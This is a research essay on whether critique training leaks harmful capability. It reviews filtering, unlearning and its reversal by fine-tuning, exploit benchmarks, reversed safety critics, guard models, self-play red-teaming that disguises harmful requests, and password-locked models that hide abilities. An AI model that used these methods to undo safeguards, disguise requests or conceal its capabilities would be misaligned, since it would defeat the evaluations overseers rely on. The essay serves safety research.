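A model that knows nothing about a hazard may be able to say that causing harm is wrong, but not whether a particular action would cause it. Similarly, someone who has never baked can say that it is unkind to ruin a neighbour's cake, but probably can't say whether opening the oven door early would ruin it. If a model can recognise a hazard and explain why it is dangerous without prior knowledge of it, a developer could train a good critic that has little dangerous knowledge to leak. Otherwise, good analysis depends on some of the same knowledge as producing the harmful output.

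Researchers have limited what models know in two ways. Data filtering removes material from the training text before training, and unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a trained model. Most of this work aimed to make models safer and did not involve critics, but a few studies also measured how well the resulting models could recognise the removed material.

### Models that have read less abuse

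*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment on toxic language, meaning profane, explicit, insulting or threatening text. The researchers removed documents that an automatic classifier scored as toxic from two large text collections, C4 and the Pile. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on the different versions of these collections, then measured how much toxic text each model produced and how well it identified toxic text. The table shows changes relative to a model trained on the whole collection.

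| Training text | Share of text kept | Identifying toxicity | Producing toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4, moderate filter | 85.8% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| C4, strictest filter | 60.8% | −5.2% | −52.1% |
| The Pile, strictest filter | 60.1% | −2.7% | −31.1% |
| C4 without its least toxic documents | 92.2% | +1.4% | +15.6% |

Both abilities fell as the filter became stricter, and both rose when the researchers removed the least toxic documents instead. The loss in identification looks small, but the researchers fine-tuned every model on labelled examples of toxic text before that test, so even a model pretrained on very little abuse had some training in identifying it. The loss was also uneven. With the strictest C4 filter, scores fell by less than two points on two of the test sets, but from 84.2 to 75.6 on the hardest set, which people had built to fool classifiers.

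Some of this may be general damage, because the strictest filter removed almost 40% of C4 and performance on unrelated questions also fell, by 2.7% on average. The two abilities also don't always rise and fall together. When Longpre and colleagues removed C4's highest-quality documents, identification got slightly worse but toxic output rose by 9.7%.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, avoided the problem of lost text by adding toxic material to a fixed amount of C4. They trained one-billion-parameter OLMo models on mixtures containing 0% to 25% text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with few restrictions on posts. Models trained on more 4chan text were better at detecting toxicity. Simple classifiers applied to the models' activations also separated toxic from harmless text more accurately, by about one percentage point on average.

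The researchers' explanation is that a model has to represent more concepts than it can give separate directions, so a concept that rarely appears in training shares its direction with unrelated ones. Training on more toxic examples gives toxicity a more distinct direction, so steering along it disturbs everything else less.

Without steering, the model trained with 10% 4chan text scored 49.5 out of 100 for toxicity on one set of prompts, compared with 41.4 for the model trained only on C4. Gentle steering away from toxicity lowered the scores to 16.3 and 36.3 respectively, and hardly affected either model's general language ability. Stronger steering lowered both scores further but did more damage to the 10% model. The benefit began to shrink when the share of 4chan text rose above 10%.

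A model can get better at recognising abuse without learning to produce it. In the SLUNG experiments described earlier, reading toxic comments without learning to write them was enough to improve recognition. The two abilities still seem to draw on much the same material. A model needs to have seen the slurs, stereotypes and coded phrases, and once it has, writing an insult takes little more.

### Rewriting harmful text instead of deleting it

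Maini and colleagues tried to keep exposing the model to harmful content but change what it learned from it. They scored web pages for harm from 0 to 5. A Llama model rewrote pages that scored 1 to 3 to keep the facts but explain the context and the risks, in formats ranging from podcasts to classroom lectures. Pages that scored 4 or 5 became the refusals and moral lessons described earlier. In one example, a web page displaying a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent tells a child what lynchings were and why people committed them.

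Training only on pages that scored 0 made the model less safe. After the mathematics fine-tuning, harmful prompts succeeded 43.8% of the time, five percentage points more than with unaltered web text. Adding the rewritten pages brought the rate below that of unaltered web text. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model that has never seen harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. The safe pages also covered fewer facts and subjects, which may have contributed to the higher success rate.

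The rewriting deliberately preserved information, so it could still leak capabilities. An explanation of lynching gives nobody a new ability, but a page about poisons rewritten the same way would still contain facts about poisons.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) retested two of the Safety Pretraining models, one trained on ordinary text and the other on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning on harmful examples, and it was considerably easier to mislead with a prompt full of examples in which an assistant complied. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering does little against propensities, such as being abusive or attempting to comply, because these require no precise information. They expected it to work much better against scientific knowledge, which a model can only get from a small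 share of its training documents.

### Leaving hazardous biology out

To test this, they needed a measure of hazardous knowledge that was safe to publish. They used the biology questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test that Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). Experts wrote the test's questions about biological, chemical and computer attacks, at a cost of more than $200,000. The questions cover knowledge that leads to or is closely related to truly dangerous information, so the test isn't itself a handbook. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. A high score is less informative, because the model may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan.

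O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Their strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of biological vocabulary, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. A less strict version used a classifier in the final stage to keep harmless documents that the list would have removed.

Even light filtering greatly reduced the model's knowledge. On questions that other models could not guess from the answer options alone, the lightly filtered model scored 33.9%, compared with 43.6% for the unfiltered model and 25% for guessing. When the options were not shown side by side, filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering had almost no effect on their general knowledge.

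The most relevant result for critics comes from an "open-book" test. The researchers wrote 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract, showing that they could use hazardous information they had never learned.

A critic reads the harmful output before writing anything, so a model that lacks the relevant knowledge could still notice that a text describes making a virus spread more easily, if the text makes this clear, and say who would suffer. It would have much more trouble noticing that a step was missing or a temperature was wrong, because the text doesn't contain the correction. Filtering should therefore damage effectiveness-focused critiques far more than harm-focused ones. This is a prediction, because the open-book test asked only for answers that the abstracts contained. O'Brien and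 colleagues also didn't train their models to chat, which makes those models unsuitable for testing refusal.

### Recognising a subject without understanding it

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, came closer to having a model judge material on a subject it had not learned. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. In some training runs, they removed whole medical documents. In others, they replaced only the medical words with placeholders and kept the rest of each document.

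Removing the words worked far better than removing whole documents. The largest model trained without them understood medical text no better than a model trained normally with 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 when whole documents were removed. Models trained on filtered text scored close to chance on medical entrance and licensing exams. They could still produce medical words but seldom used them correctly, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

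Rathi and Radford then tested what these models could recognise:

- **Medical or not.** A simple classifier reading the activations could tell medical words from others almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one. The gap narrowed as the models grew.
- **Neurology or infectious disease.** The same kind of classifier struggled to tell these two branches of medicine apart in the filtered models.
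- **Refusal.** The researchers trained each chat model to refuse health questions and answer everything else. On new health questions, the model that had never seen medical words refused about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it didn't refuse noticeably more of the ordinary questions. The model that had missed whole documents learned the rule badly and refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

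Rathi and Radford's explanation is that the filtered models learned to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Similarly, a person who can't read Greek can still tell that a page is in Greek, but not whether it is a recipe or a threat. They accept that this kind of ignorance gives little fine control within the missing subject.

That is enough for a model that only has to refuse a whole field. A critic usually has to make finer distinctions, such as between an ordinary vaccine protocol and one altered to do harm. If the result for neurology and infectious disease carries over, a model that knows no virology would flag both protocols or neither. Whether it carries over is uncertain, since the models were small and medicine is a broad subject. A classifier trained on activations also needs less information from the model than a person asking for a written explanation does.

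Offensive language and technical hazards therefore make different demands on a critic.

| What the critic has to do | Offensive language | Technical hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise it | Know the words and stereotypes, which is most of what writing it takes | Know roughly what the subject looks like |
| Explain who gets hurt | Know how the target would understand it | Know the general effects of, say, poison or infection |
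| Separate the dangerous from the harmless | Know the context and the coded meanings | Know which details matter |
| Say whether it would work | Know what wounds or persuades people | Know the procedure nearly as well as someone carrying it out |

The filtering experiments provide direct evidence on the first row and, for technical subjects, partial evidence on the third. The other two rows are reasonable guesses. If they are right, harm-focused critiques of technical content can be fairly good without hazardous knowledge, but they should stop improving once the critic needs to judge the details.

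### What unlearning leaves behind

Filtering requires training a model from scratch, which is expensive, so many researchers have tried to remove knowledge after training instead. *K-Bench* (2026) divides these methods into those that change a model's weights and those that intervene only while it runs. The second group may hide an answer without removing the underlying knowledge.

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li and colleagues proposed a method of the first kind. They called it CUT, but it is also known as RMU, as *Exploration Hacking* (2026) notes. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes how it works:

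1. The developer picks a random direction u and a number c that sets how far to push.
2. The model reads text on the subject it should forget. Training adjusts the weights so that its activations move towards c × u, whatever the text was about.
3. The model also reads unrelated text, and training keeps those activations close to what they were before.

In outline, training reduces

distance(h(forget), c × u) + α × distance(h(other), h₀(other))

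where h is the model's activations, h₀ is the original model's, and α sets how much weight to give to protecting everything else. If this succeeds, a passage about viruses turns into noise partway through the network, and the later layers have nothing to work with.

The method greatly lowered WMDP scores and mostly preserved general ability. Li and colleagues also reported that adversarial attacks failed to recover the knowledge, but they warned that unlearning could hurt defenders as much as attackers, especially in cybersecurity. The method scrambles activations on hazardous text whether the user wants help or an analysis, so a thoroughly unlearned critic would probably explain the hazard badly. A model trained on filtered data does not have this problem, because it can still read the text in front of it.

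*Deep Ignorance* provides evidence for the difference. O'Brien and colleagues tested both filtering and circuit breaking, which trains a model so that harmful text no longer produces its usual activations. Filtered models did well on the open-book questions, where the prompt contained the answer, but models with circuit breaking often failed them.

### Bringing unlearned facts back

Li and colleagues' claim that the knowledge was hard to recover was soon contradicted. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether unlearning removes facts or only hides them. They chose sets of facts that reveal little about one another, such as the years of unrelated twentieth-century events. After making Llama 3 8B unlearn a whole set, they retrained it on 628 of the questions and tested it on 157 others. If unlearning had removed the facts,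 the retraining should not have helped the model answer those 157 questions.

For facts from pretraining, the retrained models regained at least 88% of their original accuracy with all three unlearning methods tested, including RMU, as long as the unlearning had done little damage to other abilities. This slightly overstates the recovery because it counts lucky guesses. On a four-option test where the original model scores 60%, regaining 88% means scoring about 53%, which restores roughly four-fifths of the original margin over the 25% expected from guessing. Most of the information had evidently stayed in the weights.

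Later comparisons had similar results. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical text until they matched an ordinary model. The model treated with RMU needed about one-thirteenth as much text as the model that had never seen medical words. O'Brien and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on Wikipedia text that wasn't specifically about biology quickly undid circuit breaking, but it didn't change the filtered models' scores.

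### Why critiques could have the same effect

Suppose a developer uses unlearning to suppress a model's knowledge of hazardous biology, then trains it to criticise harmful answers about biology. Training on these critiques could restore the unlearned facts even if the critiques don't contain them. Deeb and Roger recovered unlearned facts by training on other facts from the same set, and training on critiques would also make the model read and write about the unlearned subject. Making the suppressed knowledge usable again would help reduce the model's loss on critiques that identify which step is dangerous.

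This is an inference, since those experiments retrained on quiz questions and ordinary documents, not critiques. The risk is probably highest for effectiveness-focused critiques, which state technical facts. The Wikipedia result suggests that harm-focused critiques might not be safe either, at least with circuit breaking, because text unrelated to biology was enough to revive the knowledge. Knowledge revived by critiques would count as capability leakage even though it had been in the model all along.

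A higher score on a multiple-choice test after critique training might not mean that dangerous knowledge has leaked. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude rewrite biology papers so that their technical content was false, hoping that training on them would make their filtered models even more ignorant. It often raised the models' scores instead. The researchers suspect that the papers made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit hints in the test questions, without teaching them anything dangerous. Critique training could raise scores in the same way.

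Filtered models have much less hazardous knowledge to revive. They largely resisted fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about hazardous biology. The 10,000 critiques in the earlier calculation came to two million tokens, less than 1% of that, but critiques could teach more per token. A research paper is mostly background, whereas a stronger teacher's critique might state the missing step in one sentence. A model that can use hazardous information from its prompt could use that step as soon as it had learned it.

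## Cybersecurity, chemistry and other fields where analysis is close to production

The harm a critique can do depends on how much work a reader would still have to do to cause it. Explaining why a slur hurts people adds very little, because anyone who knows the slur can already use it. Explaining a flaw in a computer program may give an attacker most of what they need to break in. In chemistry, even a correct explanation leaves a lot of practical work. The table gives a rough comparison based on judgement, not measurement.

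| Field | What an effectiveness-focused critique adds | What is left to do | How to find out whether it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | Very little | Almost nothing | See how people react |
| Scam messages | Which lines would make a reader suspicious | Rewrite those lines | Send the message to people |
| Attacks on software | Where the flaw is and why it matters | Turn the flaw into a working attack | Run the attack on a copy of the program |
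| Hazardous chemistry | Which part of a plan is mistaken | Obtain materials and do the practical work | Do the experiment |

Software is also unusual because the critic doesn't have to read anything harmful. When a model finds a security flaw in ordinary code, its critique is useful and honest, but it also shows an attacker where to start. The 2024 CriticGPT paper raised this concern without measuring it, and much better data is now available.

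### From finding a flaw to exploiting it

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company gave it only to selected organisations. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and distinguishes finding a weakness in software (vulnerability discovery) from turning a known weakness into an attack (exploit development), for example by working out how to make the program run the attacker's commands.

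Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. Its improvement at finding vulnerabilities was much less clear. Among 21 organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had also offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for them, so some of the increase may have come from searching harder. In curl, a heavily audited code library where earlier AI tools had apparently left little to find, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

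Models could therefore analyse flaws before they could reliably exploit them. Claude Opus 4.6 found a series of crashes in Firefox, but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes a test based on those crashes, in which models had to survey them, choose the most promising and build an exploit. Nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes used the same two bugs. When the researchers removed those bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model, did better than before. After reading a few transcripts, they suspected that Sonnet had also recognised the two bugs as the best candidates but couldn't exploit them, and that without them it spent its time on bugs it could handle. If so, Sonnet scored lower in the original test because it was good at judging which bugs were most promising.

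*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test of how useful an explanation is. The ExploitBench benchmark gives a model 41 old flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, along with the patch that fixed each one. A patch is close to a perfect critique, because it shows which lines were wrong and what they should have been. Every model tested could trigger the flaws, but only the more recent ones got any further. Mythos Preview gained full control of the V8 process in 21 of the 41 cases, and no other model did so in the same setup. A second benchmark, ExploitGym, supplies a description of each of 898 flaws. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of them in the intended way, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6.

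The same explanation was therefore much more useful to Mythos Preview than to Opus 4.6. Training Opus 4.6 to find more flaws probably wouldn't have made it a much better attacker, because it was already finding flaws that it couldn't exploit. A model like Mythos Preview might be able to exploit each additional flaw it finds. Experiments on weaker models could easily underestimate how much capability a stronger model would gain by learning from a critique.

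Skill can also transfer from production to analysis. Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms than earlier models, which Epoch AI attributes partly to the model's ability to check a suspected flaw by attacking it. In the mathematics experiments, learning to produce answers helped with judging them less than learning to judge helped with producing them. Hacking may be different because a successful attack proves that the suspected flaw is real.

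Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview classes vulnerability detection as dual use, exploit development as high-risk dual use, and making computer worms as prohibited. Anthropic plans to block prohibited uses and, in many or most cases, exploit development in generally released models with strong hacking skills. Defenders could still use these models to analyse their code, but the blocks would protect less well if an attacker could give the analysis to another model to write the exploit.

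### Hacking ability from ordinary training

Anthropic said in April 2026 that it had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to hack. It attributed the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which it said also made the model better at fixing flaws. A British government test, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, gives this account some support. It found a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks, which require planning and persistence as well as knowledge of security.

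However, a company that doesn't set out to teach hacking can still include a lot of security material in its training data. To find out how much that material contributes, a developer would have to train a second version of the model without it. Moonshot did something close to this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model released in October 2026.

Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model's ability to find and exploit flaws rising steadily as training continued. The company traced the rise to security content in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Baptista (2026) reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that Moonshot removed such material from both and kept the general coding tasks. The company said it did not want to release open weights that would extend the frontier of hacking ability.

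Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts at each task. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results.

| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
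| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

The version without the cuts improved on K3 by 57.2 percentage points and the released version by 47.7, so the released version kept about 83% of the improvement. The cuts look more effective if we count failures, which doubled from 9.5% without the cuts to 19% with them. A harder test might have shown a larger difference, because the version without the cuts was already close to the maximum score.

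Harmless training should not be credited with all the capability that survived. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training. It therefore probably kept K3's knowledge of hacking, whereas the filtered biology models were never trained on the hazardous material. Moonshot's filter may also have missed some security content. The harmless training could have taught the model new skills or helped it use knowledge that K3 had but applied badly.

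K3 also shows that hacking ability doesn't automatically follow from being good at other things. The Decoder reported that it scored close to the leading American models on popular benchmarks. But it scored only 32.2% on a joint British and American government test of hacking ability, compared with an average of 76.2% for top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The additional training then more than doubled its score on the exploit test, but raised its score on one of Moonshot's coding benchmarks only from 55.95% to 61.2%, though points on different tests aren't equivalent. Possible explanations for the larger hacking gain include practice at long tasks with many steps and leftover security material.

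Removing harmful examples from critique training may therefore not be enough. A critic that reviews large amounts of ordinary code could become better at hacking without ever reading malware. If a model's hacking improved after training on critiques of malware, we couldn't assume that the malware was responsible, because critiques of harmless programs might have had nearly the same effect.

Harmless training can have a similar effect in chemistry. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found that training on harmless material from an adjacent field recovered about 40% of a capability gap on hazardous tasks. More than half of the gap remained, so keeping hazardous material out of training still helps. It should help most with specialised facts, as in O'Brien and colleagues' biology experiments. Hacking seems to rely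 more on general skill, which a developer can't filter out without making the model a worse programmer.

### Choosing among attempts

A critic can also improve the output without changing the model that writes it. Suppose again that one in twenty of a model's recipes for a sinking sponge cake would work. Someone who uses the first recipe succeeds 5% of the time. If the model writes 16 recipes and a perfect critic picks one that works whenever there is one, the user fails only when all 16 are duds. The chance of that is 0.95^16, or about 44%, so the success rate is

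1 − 0.95^16 ≈ 56%.

The writer produces no better recipes than before, so a test that graded one recipe at a time would show no change. LLaVA-Critic-R1 used the same approach on image questions by having a model choose among its own answers.

This 56% is a best case, because it assumes that every recipe has the same independent chance of working. If the model instead has a 10% chance with half of the cakes people ask about and no chance with the others, perhaps because it lacks some fact about them, the average for a single attempt is still 5%. But 16 attempts with a perfect critic raise it to only 41%, because the critic has no working recipe to choose for the cakes the model can't make.

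Real critics also make mistakes. Let p be the share of recipes that work, s the share of working recipes that the critic approves, and f the share of duds that it approves by mistake. The critic then approves a fraction a = ps + (1 − p)f of all recipes. If the user picks at random from the approved ones, the chance of success with n attempts is approximately

(1 − (1 − a)^n) × ps/a.

The first part is the chance that the critic approves at least one recipe, and the second is the share of approved recipes that work. For p = 5% and n = 16, the formula gives the following results.

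| Critic | Working recipes approved | Duds approved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge of whether the cake sinks | 100% | 0% | 56% |
| Good judge | 80% | 5% | 35% |
| Fair judge | 80% | 10% | 27% |
| Judge of harmfulness only | 100% | 100% | 5% |

With the fair judge, even unlimited attempts would succeed only 30% of the time, because about 70% of what it approves is duds. Halving the judge's false approvals helps more, raising the success rate from 27% to 35%. Critique training could improve the judge in this way.

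The critic in the last row judges only harmfulness. All 16 recipes are attempts to humiliate the neighbour, so it approves every one, and the user does no better than picking at random. To raise the success rate, a critic has to judge effectiveness, which here means predicting whether the cake will sink. Training on harm-focused critiques should therefore add little to this kind of selection, unless the critic learns to rate a plan as more harmful when it is more likely to work.

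In hacking, an attacker often already has a nearly perfect way to tell whether an attack worked. ExploitBench checks each attack with programs, without human or model graders. In another benchmark that Cheng and colleagues describe, models steal funds from simulated smart contracts, which are programs that manage cryptocurrency, and the simulation measures how much they take. With eight tries at each contract, Mythos Preview took a total of about $35 million in simulated funds. Moonshot's test allows three attempts per task and also relies on being able to tell which one worked. An attacker can check attempts in the same way on a private copy of the software, so a trained critic would add little help in choosing among them.

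A critic would be more useful to someone writing scams or planning hazardous chemistry, where testing is slow or dangerous and might alert the authorities. But the difficulty of testing also makes it hard for a developer to train the critic well. Using a trained critic to select outputs is therefore most worrying where outcomes are hard to test but experts can predict them fairly well.

### Reversing a critic

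A critic built to prevent harm can also help someone cause it. Fabio Urbina and colleagues warned of this in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022). Their company's drug-design software proposed molecules, and a toxicity predictor steered it away from dangerous ones. As an exercise for a security conference, they made the system favour toxicity instead, and it soon proposed large numbers of molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic. They made none of them. Producing a molecule takes much more than predicting that it is toxic, and such a predictor may be wrong about unfamiliar molecules.

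The predictor had learned only to score molecules, and another program proposed them. The predictor was easy to reverse because it measured the property that makes a molecule dangerous. In terms of the cake example, it judged effectiveness, even though its purpose was safety.

Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026) have since applied the idea to language models in *Reverse Constitutional AI*, inverting a constitution so that a model's critiques and revisions produced toxic data for safety testing.

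The usefulness of a reversed critic depends on what its score measures. Reversing a critic that scores offensive language can guide a model towards nastier insults, because an insult's harm comes mostly from its offensiveness. If a scam critic's only criticism is that fraud hurts people, reversing it might produce messages that sound more sinister and would probably fool fewer readers. A critic that scores convincing scams as more severe than clumsy ones would be much more useful to a fraudster. Developers have good reason to want severity scores that reflect the real danger, but more accurate scores are also more useful to someone reversing the critic.

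## How to test whether harmful ability has grown

No published study appears to have directly tested whether critique training makes a model more capable of harm. A few have tested closely related questions, and what they left out shows what a direct test would need.

### Safety classifiers that explain their verdicts

Guard models are safety classifiers that read a conversation and label it safe or unsafe. Some also learn to explain the label, which is a form of harm-focused critique training. Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkGuard*, started with Llama Guard 3, an eight-billion-parameter guard model, and with requests and replies that people had labelled for harm. GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model wrote explanations of the labels. The training loss was

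−log P(label | conversation) − log P(critique | conversation, label).

The researchers also trained a copy on the labels alone, which removes the second term. They scored the models with F1, which falls when a classifier misses harmful text or flags harmless text. Across four tests, the critique-trained model averaged 74.8 out of 100, the label-trained copy 72.3 and the original model 64.4.

In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on about 127,000 examples with reasoning written by GPT-4o. The model learned to reason before giving its verdict, and averaged 83.3. A version trained on the same number of labels without reasoning averaged 67.5. But a version trained on labels from only one of the four data sources averaged 78.9, so the reasoning may have contributed less than the first comparison suggests.

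Both studies report how well the models classified text, but not whether the models had become better at writing harmful text. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which presents another guard model, warns that people could use such a model to write jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's refusals.

Each study nevertheless produced a pair of models that differ mainly in whether they learned from explanations. The GuardReasoner team released its data, code and models, so another group could add the missing measurement with fairly little effort. The pair isn't ideal. The reasoning model writes about 260 tokens per case and the label model about 17, so the reasoning model learned from far more text, and any gain in ability might come from that. The explanations also focus on why a conversation is unsafe, so a reassuring result would be weak evidence about critiques that focus on effectiveness.

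### One model as attacker and defender

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang et al., 2025) describes Self-RedTeam, a method that trains a single model to attack and defend itself. The model first acts as the attacker, rewriting a harmful request to disguise it, and then as the defender, answering the rewritten request. A separate classifier judges the answer. The attacker earns a reward when the answer is harmful, and the defender earns one when it is safe. Half of the original requests are harmless, and the defender loses reward for refusing those.

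Self-RedTeam training made the models safer. On one set of disguised harmful requests, the share that Qwen2.5-14B answered harmfully fell from 74% to 37%. The models' attacks were also more varied than those of a model trained only to attack, which used one tactic in 86% of its attacks. No tactic made up more than 30% of Self-RedTeam's attacks.

The researchers measured refusals, attack success, attack variety and general ability. They did not test hazardous knowledge, or disable refusal after training to see how harmful the answers could be. One of their models started with refusal disabled, but training restored it, and the model's share of safe replies to StrongREJECT requests rose from 12% to 91%. A tester therefore has to disable refusal after training, even if it was already disabled at the start.

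Self-RedTeam also rewards the model directly for writing attacks. If the model's harmful ability had grown, the cause could have been practice at writing attacks rather than learning to recognise or avoid harm.

### Getting a model to show what it can do

A model that refuses every request scores zero for harmful output, whatever it is able to write. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability, which means doing well on typical prompts, and possessing it, which means that some reasonable prompt would make the model do well. A prompt that contains a French dictionary isn't a reasonable test of whether a model knows French words, because the prompt supplies the knowledge.

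To find out how well fine-tuning reveals hidden abilities, the researchers hid some on purpose. They trained a DeepSeek coding model with seven billion parameters to write good programs when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to copy the poor answers of a much smaller model. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password.

For tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Reinforcement learning also worked in many cases without any good examples, as long as the locked model sometimes got an answer right. When the task was to explain the mistake in a piece of code, fine-tuning improved the model's critiques quickly, but they never became as good as the ones it wrote with the password.

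These hidden abilities were probably easier to find than natural ones, because the researchers had first trained the model to do the tasks well. In a small experiment with models that had learned to hide an ability from the start of training, recovering it took two to four times as much data. Failing to elicit an ability is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks it.

OpenAI applied elicitation to real hazards before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. It trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to estimate what a skilled attacker could do with it (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The release candidate scored zero on a set of long-form biology questions because it refused to answer them. After the extra training, it scored above 20%, roughly the expert level.

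The training both removed refusals and taught biology, so that rise doesn't measure a gain in ability. The researchers also made a version with only the refusals removed, which is the right baseline for measuring what the rest of the training added. They attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to better use of a web browser. In cybersecurity, where the original model never refused, further training made little difference.

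In one of the biology training tasks, the model had to find mistakes that another model had planted in laboratory protocols, which closely resembles effectiveness-focused critique. This may be the closest to a direct test, because the researchers both used critique-like training and measured hazardous ability after removing refusals. But they mixed this task with several others and did not measure its effect separately. The model also remained worse than experts at finding such mistakes.

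### A controlled experiment

Researchers could test directly for growth in harmful ability, without using anything dangerous, by writing a baking simulator with invented ingredients and rules that a model couldn't have learned in pretraining. For example, a cake containing a certain powder might collapse if it cools before the tenth minute. The researchers would teach the model most of the rules through ordinary documents, withhold the rest, and train it to refuse requests for recipes that ruin a neighbour's cake. The simulator could then check whether any sabotaged recipe ruined the cake.

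The researchers would next collect both successful and unsuccessful sabotaged recipes from a copy of the model that doesn't refuse. They would then divide further copies of the refusing model into five groups.

| Group | Training text | What the group controls for or tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | The model's own answers to ordinary questions | The effect of fine-tuning itself |
| Bare labels | Recipes marked "harmful" or "harmless" | Reading and classifying sabotage |
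| Harm-focused critiques | Who would be upset by each sabotaged recipe, and why it is wrong | Explaining harm |
| Effectiveness-focused critiques | Whether each sabotaged recipe would work, and what is missing | Judging and improving sabotage |
| Harmless critiques | Equally long critiques of harmless text | Practice at writing critiques |

The first group trains on its own answers because fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour whatever the subject. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes a control of this kind. Safety declined much less when a model trained on its own answers than when it trained on new ones, which suggests that the new content caused most of the decline.

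The same person or model should write the critiques for all three critique groups. Otherwise, one group might improve only because its critic was more skilled. Critiques of ordinary recipes might also teach a model how to make a cake sink, so the harmless critiques would ideally come in two versions, one about ordinary recipes and one about an unrelated subject such as school essays.

After training, the researchers would take four measurements:

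- **Knowledge.** The model answers multiple-choice questions about the simulator's rules. Some of the questions cover rules that the critiques stated, and others cover rules that appeared only in the original documents. A third set covers rules that no training text contained. Scores on this last set should stay at chance, and if they rise, the questions probably contain hints.
- **Ability.** Once the model has stopped refusing, it writes one sabotaged recipe for each of several hundred cakes, and the simulator counts how many sink.
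- **Willingness.** The model receives plain requests for sabotage with no attempt to get past its refusals, and the researchers count how often it complies.
- **General reasoning.** The model takes an unrelated mathematics test.

*Token Buncher* (2025), a study of defences against harmful fine-tuning, similarly reports separate scores for how harmful a model's answers are, how well the model does on benign tasks, and how well it does on harmful tasks that require expert knowledge.

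The willingness and ability tests need different versions of the model, because removing refusals destroys the evidence about willingness. The researchers should also check that refusals are close to zero in every group before they compare abilities, because critique training, like extended refusals, might make refusal harder to disable. Dropping refused requests from the comparison would not solve this, because a model might refuse mainly the requests it would have answered best.

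During elicitation, researchers should give each group the same few examples of sabotage and test ability after one example, then four, then sixteen. Too many examples would teach every group to sabotage cakes and hide the effect of the critiques. If the other groups catch up after four examples, the critiques mostly made an existing ability easier to use. A gap that remains after many examples suggests a larger change.

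| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The effectiveness-focused group sinks more cakes than the harmless-critique group and knows more of the rules, but is no better at mathematics | Capability leakage |
| All the critique groups sink more cakes than the "nothing new" group, by about the same amount, and all improve at mathematics | Better general reasoning |
| A group complies with more plain requests but sinks no more cakes once every group has stopped refusing | Greater willingness alone |
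| A group gets worse at both sabotage and mathematics | General damage, which could hide a leak |

The last result is a realistic possibility. *Safety Tax* (2025) found that safety training lowered a reasoning model's average accuracy on reasoning tasks by about 7% when the safety examples included reasoning and by about 31% when they were short refusals. If critique training did similar damage, a model could learn several useful facts about sabotage and still write worse recipes. The leak might then show up only in the knowledge questions.

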